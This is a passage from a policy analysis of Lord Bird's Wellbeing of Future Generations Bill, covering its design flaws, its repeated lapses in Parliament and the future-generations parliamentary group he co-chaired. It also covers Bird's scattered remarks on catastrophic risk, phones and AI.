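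True feared that a commission whose members served for seven years could "embed a particular view of the future", when the purpose of Parliament is to bring different views together. The commission would not have set the national goals, which limits the danger. But it would have chosen which bodies to review and what to recommend, and its members would have outlasted the Parliament that approved them. The bill did not stagger their terms, so the first members could all have left at the same time. The changing citizens' panel would have brought in other opinions, though the commission would only have had to publish a response to them.

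He also thought that a new body could let departments "off the hook" by doing their thinking for them. This objection applies poorly to the bill, which gave every department its own objectives, assessments and responsible minister. It applies a little better to Bird's 2020 speech, in which he imagined a commission telling ministers, "Hang on, you can't do this".

True's doubts about enforcement are more serious. He found it hard to see how the duties could work in court. Lord Thomas had already answered this by saying that the commission could turn a broad duty into a specific recommendation for a court to enforce. A judge would then only have to decide whether a department had, for example, reopened the children's centres it was told to reopen, rather than what prosperity means.

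This is the cleverest part of the design, but the bill undercuts it. A body could lawfully reject a recommendation if it decided on "an alternative course of action", and the bill does not require the alternative to be adequate. Members of the public could also skip the recommendation and ask a judge whether an objective did the most for every goal. Gethin Thomas thought the bill's ambition laudable but expected practical difficulties with such a broad duty. He also warned that a government already hoping to limit judicial review would not welcome a new way to sue it.

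### Paperwork and appointments

Lord Walney, a former Labour MP who sat without a party, supported the bill but worried that its impact assessments could add work for overstretched public bodies without improving their decisions. He said that such assessments are a blunt tool even when the outcome is well defined, and that wellbeing is not well defined. Shipley thought that equality and environmental assessments do make a difference, and Lord Whitty denied that the bill was a tick-box exercise, calling it "a whole new way of taking decisions".

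Walney has the stronger argument, at least on the bill's text as it stood. The duty applied to decisions of any size, so it would apparently have covered any of England's roughly 10,000 parish councils that changed its grass-cutting budget. A body could avoid an assessment by publishing its reasons, which would have spared parish councils but also let large departments do the same. A threshold requiring full assessments for major decisions and none for minor ones would have helped.

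Baroness Garden of Frognal objected to letting the prime minister appoint the commission, because she expected the members to be mostly party political. The bill had more protection against this than her speech suggested. The relevant committees, including the joint committee, had to interview and recommend candidates, and both Houses then had to approve them. Even a government with a large Commons majority could not count on winning the vote in the Lords.

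Political pressure would more likely have come through money. Ministers would have decided the commission's funding and approved its staff numbers and pay, so a government that disliked the commission could have left it short of money. Ministers could also have dismissed members they judged unfit.

### The campaign and the bill's passage

Bird and The Big Issue promoted the bill through a cross-party campaign called Today for Tomorrow. The David Hume Institute's *Wales Future Generations Act* (2020) summarised the campaign's first demand as preventing problems such as poverty and the climate crisis instead of dealing only with emergencies. The Carnegie UK Trust, a wellbeing charity, gave its support in *Today for Tomorrow* (Ormston 2019), nine days after the first bill appeared. Candidates at the December 2019 election also pledged their support. Labour's manifesto promised a future generations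 bill of its own, but the party lost the election. The campaign later had the support of more than 70 of the 650 MPs, according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Wellbeing of Future Generations*.

Members introduced six bills in less than three years. First reading is a formality, and the first real debate comes at second reading.

| Introduced | Sponsor | Furthest stage | End |
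|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2019, Lords | Baroness Jones of Moulsecoomb, for Bird | First reading | Lapsed before the December 2019 election |
| 8 January 2020, Lords | Bird | Second reading, 13 March 2020 | Lapsed in April 2021 |
| 24 March 2020, Commons | Caroline Lucas, Green | First reading | Lapsed in April 2021 |
| 20 May 2021, Lords | Bird | Passed the Lords, 4 February 2022 | Lapsed in the Commons, April 2022 |
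| June 2021, Commons | Simon Fell, Conservative | First reading | Lapsed in April 2022 |
| 8 July 2022, Lords | Bird | First reading | Lapsed in October 2023 |

Neither House voted any of the bills down. Each bill ran out of time when its session ended. Lord Brooke of Alverthorpe, a Labour supporter of the bill, predicted this in June 2021. He expected the minister to offer "lovely words of comfort", and said that if the bill got through the Lords, nobody would find time for it in the Commons.

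Most of the 2021 bill's critics had been willing to let it proceed so that they could improve it in committee, where peers go through a bill line by line. Garden and Walney looked forward to that stage. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, for Labour, asked whether ministers had kept an earlier promise to examine the Welsh experience closely, and True said that the government would use the committee stage to do so. But nobody proposed an amendment, and on 10 November 2021 the House agreed to Bird's motion to skip the committee stage.

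Bird's supporters had good reason to keep quiet, because amendments would have delayed the bill. The Lords therefore approved it on 4 February 2022 without debating its details, including the escape clause for recommendations, the missing threshold for assessments and the arrangement for fines. Bird told peers that day that some government departments, which he did not name, were very much in favour of the idea.

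The bill arrived in the Commons a few days later, with Fell as its sponsor. He was a backbencher in the governing party, which may have helped Bird present the bill as cross-party, but Fell had no control over the timetable. Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] 2021-22* lists its second reading for 6 May 2022, but the session had ended on 28 April. Bird reintroduced the bill in July with the same long title, and it was never debated again.

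## Catastrophic risk, technology and the parliamentary group Bird co-chaired

One of Bird's closest allies in the campaign was the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal cross-party group of MPs and peers with no official powers. It grew out of research on catastrophic risk, the risk of an event that would kill or ruin a large part of a population, such as a severe pandemic. The researchers also studied existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Bird came to the group from his work on homelessness and has said much less about these dangers than its founders.

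### How the group began

Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, members of a Cambridge student society, studied how different countries represent future generations. They argued that better policy for future generations would reduce existential risk, and proposed a parliamentary group as a first step. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) helped students set up the group in October 2017.

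Martin Rees, an astronomer and crossbench peer who co-founded the centre, told the first meeting that most children born now would live into the 22nd century. He thought even medieval governments had planned better for the long term. Simon Beard, a researcher at the centre, spoke about the difficulty of regulating technologies such as AI, whose potential may be unknown during the years when people can still influence how they develop. Rees became one of the group's first officers. Bird was not an officer at first, but by March 2019 he was co-chair and was planning his bill.

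That month two paid coordinators, Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, took over from the students. In its first impact report, the APPG for Future Generations put the cost of the next 15 months at about £38,000. The money came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. All four have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

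The group's membership rose from 23 parliamentarians in March 2019 to 100 in January 2021, according to Sam Hilton. Joining meant little more than adding a name to a list, and a typical event in 2021 drew 13 parliamentarians. The *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) counted seven MPs as highly engaged.

Bird and his team at The Big Issue led the campaign for the bill, and the group's staff gave it about a quarter of their time. In January 2021 the two teams ran a "Wellbeing Week", in which young supporters lobbied 66 MPs from eight parties in five-minute sessions. The group's staff helped redraft the bill to appeal to a Conservative House of Commons and introduced the campaign to Simon Fell, who became the bill's sponsor there. Bird and Fell wrote to the Attorney General after a German court ruled that the country's climate policies breached the rights of future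 generations. The Attorney General's office replied that existing arrangements were sufficient.

Yet in October 2021, four months before the Lords passed the bill, Brian and Hilton advised the group to focus less on the bill "in its current form" and to seek smaller changes in the same direction.

### Claims and results

The group's best claim to influence is that it brought about a Lords committee on how the country plans for risk. In 2020 Rees and 16 other members of the group persuaded the House to set up a year-long Special Inquiry Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Management, with the power to demand evidence from the government. The group's staff believed nobody else was asking for such an inquiry. Covid must have made peers more receptive, but the link between the group's request and the committee is direct and easy to trace. A committee can only make recommendations, though, and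 the group acknowledged in its 2020 report that it had not yet changed any UK policy or law.

A year later it claimed two more successes. In March 2021 the government had promised to review its approach to risk assessment, after Hilton and Baylon published a paper on the subject. Brian and Hilton gave the group 85% of the credit and put the chance that the promise depended on its work at 67%. They had a letter of thanks from the Deputy National Security Adviser to support this. But the pandemic gave the government good reason to review its risk planning anyway, and Brian and Hilton admitted that their easy success might mean officials already had similar plans.

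The other success was a promise by the Scottish National Party (SNP) to make public bodies consider the long-term effects of their decisions. Philippa Whitford, an SNP MP and vice-chair of the group, had taken a resolution to her party's conference with the staff's help. For this promise, Brian and Hilton put both figures at 95%, which looks too high. Other charities were already pressing for a law on sustainable development, and the party used the charities' preferred term in the title of the proposed bill.

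On this basis, Brian and Hilton calculated that the group achieved a major policy success for every £35,000 it spent. But the Scottish and UK successes they counted were promises, and Hilton later wrote that a government commitment is not the same as a policy change.

Hilton revisited the claims in December 2025 and found "incremental, although not transformative" changes in how the UK identifies and manages extreme risks. Some further work may not be public. Scotland had made minimal progress, and Hilton thought a new commissioner there somewhat unlikely. The group had never published its inquiry into long-term policymaking, despite interviewing former ministers and heads of the civil service. Hilton was still proud of what such a small team had done, but now thought work on specific risks might have achieved more than trying to improve government in general. He is a former coordinator assessing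 his own work, though his assessment is more modest than the one he made in 2021.

Baylon ran the group alone from 2022 and moved its work towards defence, Ukraine and scenario planning. In early 2024 she went to the United States because of a family emergency, and the group had no steady income to pay for a replacement. It lost its registration in March 2024, then registered again and resumed events in November 2025. Hilton mentions new officers but does not name them, and it is unclear whether Bird is one.

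### Bird on catastrophe

Bird discussed catastrophe at some length in *Lord Bird on the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, a 2022 interview on Hear This Idea, a podcast about philosophy and effective altruism. Fin, one of the hosts, suggested that a longer planning horizon might have led the government to stockpile masks before Covid and saved tens of thousands of lives. Bird answered that prevention meant giving people skills and education, so that they could eat properly and stay out of hospital. Healthier people do cope better with many infections, but his answer addressed poverty rather than pandemic preparation.

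Bird raised existential risk only when the hosts asked him to recommend books and films. He chose *Don't Look Up*, a comedy about a comet heading for Earth, and added that he had occasionally worked with CSER and that asteroids were "up there with existential risks". He then turned to Russia's war in Ukraine, arguing that the West had humiliated Russia after the Soviet collapse and that a future generations law passed 50 years earlier might have prevented the war. He admitted that he did not know how, except that it would come down to education.

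Bird said that in October 2019 the National Risk Register, the government's public list of major threats, had found Britain well prepared for a pandemic, and that the government then closed its pandemic committee. He blamed a habit of looking only two or five years ahead and wanted the government to look 25 years ahead.

This account is muddled. In 2019 the government did close a cabinet committee that dealt with such threats, but it published no new risk register that year, and earlier editions had ranked pandemic flu among the most serious risks. Bird may have been thinking of the Global Health Security Index, which placed Britain second in the world in October 2019. Ministers already knew that a pandemic could come within five years, so looking 25 years ahead would have added little.

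Some of Bird's hopes for the climate rest on technology. He told the hosts he was attracted to seeding clouds to make rain and feeding algae in the sea so that they absorb carbon. He did not mention side effects, although large experiments on the oceans need the kind of long-term assessment he wanted.

### Bird on phones and AI

In the interview, Bird complained that "we're anaesthetising our children" with gadgets and limiting their ability to take on new ideas. He did not mention AI. He had raised children's digital separation in the Lords in June 2021, and in an older column, *What's so smart about smartphones?*, he accused Apple and its imitators of stealing children's energy and creativity.

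Bird was still writing about phones in July 2026. *What a train journey told me about our relationship with technology* (Bird, 2026) described men on a crowded train who resented moving a bag or their feet for him. He wondered whether their phones had stopped them noticing other people's needs. The column mentioned AI only where he described writing in his notebook with "my brain unshrunk by AI". He also wrote that a carriage full of schoolchildren had cheerfully cleared a path for him earlier that day, so the column is weak evidence even for his point about phones.

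Three undated columns deal with AI more directly. In a Big Issue column, Bird recalled working as a butcher's boy at 14, delivering meat in Knightsbridge to customers who treated him like a machine. He feared that people who leave decisions to AI would become less capable and end up as "extensions of the machines themselves".

Big Issue's *Why we should rename artificial intelligence to 'unnatural intelligence'* is closer to the Cambridge researchers' worries. Bird wrote that the world had no leadership to control what was coming, and that people were in serious trouble unless they controlled "our galloping artificiality". But by artificiality he also meant phones, consumer culture and the class system.

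In a New Year column, *AI might show the way, but only humanity can save us*, Bird noted that people were developing AI as a lethal weapon. He imagined humanoids that might rule the world and keep people in zoos, or might solve the problems of poverty and war where humans had failed. He asked readers to forgive him for being "rather fanciful".

Bird has written about losing control of AI, but only in passing. In these columns he did not say how likely it was or propose a policy to prevent it. He writes much more consistently about the harm that machines and their owners do to workers and children. His work with Rees and CSER is not evidence that he shares their view of existential risk.

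His known record in Parliament supports the same conclusion. Parallel Parliament's *Lord Bird Alert Sample*, which covers May to November 2025, lists speeches on subjects including renting, policing and Heathrow, and written questions about health inequality, but nothing on AI. He did not speak on 8 January 2026, when the House of Lords (2026) debated whether advanced AI could escape human control. Baroness Browning, a Conservative, spoke in that debate of her concern for future generations.

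UK Parliament's *Lords debates development of advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) does not mention Bird among the speakers that July, but it names only some of them. It is also unclear whether he spoke in the House of Lords debates on a moratorium on superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) on 29 January 2026 or on AI's effects on relationships and society on 5 June 2026. In the June debate, Lord Waldegrave of North Hill, a Conservative, also talked about machines keeping people in a zoo, but he used the image to argue for regulation.

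### The bill and a pandemic

Others saw Bird's bill as a way to reduce such risks. Wera Hobhouse, a Liberal Democrat MP and vice-chair of the group, told the Commons in May 2021 that a future generations law would help the country prepare for pandemics, nuclear proliferation and future technologies. The group's staff had drafted some of her speech.

A month later, Lord Bourne of Aberystwyth told the Lords that a pandemic exercise in 2016 had revealed a shortage of ventilators and that nothing had followed. This was an overstatement, because officials did some further planning, including drafting emergency legislation, before the government moved staff to preparations for a no-deal Brexit. But much of the work was unfinished when Covid arrived.

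If the 2021 bill had already been law, its most obvious tool would have been the futures and forecasting report due within a year of each general election. After the 2017 election, each department would have had to publish its plans for long-term risks by June 2018, about a year and a half before the virus reached Britain. The health department would almost certainly have included pandemics. But it could have described its plans in general terms without mentioning ventilators, since the government kept the findings of the 2016 exercise confidential until 2020.

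The impact assessment would have been less useful, because failing to buy ventilators is not a change in spending or policy. Moving staff from pandemic planning to Brexit might have counted as a change of policy, and assessing it could have been valuable, but the department itself would have decided whether it counted.

The Future Generations Commission would have had the best chance of forcing a response. It could have recommended a larger stock of ventilators and gone to court if the department ignored it. But it would first have had to learn of the shortage, with only a small budget for all the subjects the bill covered. The department could then have chosen a different solution, such as a contract to buy ventilators in an emergency.

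That might even have been the better choice. Hospitals did not run out of ventilators in spring 2020, partly because the government rushed to get more, but shortages of protective equipment were serious. An order to fix only the problem Bourne mentioned would have left the country badly prepared in other ways. The commission would have done more good by making the department publish everything the exercise had found and report regularly on what it had fixed.

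### Risks outside the bill's reach

A British law could have made departments prepare for a disaster that began abroad, but it could not have prevented one. Neither a foreign laboratory that had an accident nor a foreign government planning a war would have had any duty to the commission. In the case of Ukraine, Bird's law might have required ministers to assess British decisions on arms or aid, but it probably could not have done more.

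Bird's 2020 bill placed a duty on private companies, but the 2021 version dropped it. Keeping it could have narrowed the gap in the bill's coverage of companies. Under the 2021 version, a company in London developing a dangerous AI system for sale would have had no duty to assess it. A government department that wanted to use the system might have had to publish an assessment, but only after the system had been built.

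The bill would also have put little pressure on a government that delayed regulation. In the debate on 8 January 2026, the minister, Lord Leong, said most AI should be regulated at the point of use. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether this gave the developers of general AI a free pass, and Leong replied that the government was still working out at which level to regulate. Bird's bill would have required an impact assessment for new rules on developers, but not for further delay. The 25-year report could have made ministers explain their plans, but only once in each Parliament.

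Extinction is an awkward case even for the future generations principle, because if there are no later generations, nobody is left with unmet needs. A sensible judge would probably still find that a policy risking extinction broke the principle, but Bird wrote it with poverty and a damaged environment in mind, which harm people who will exist.
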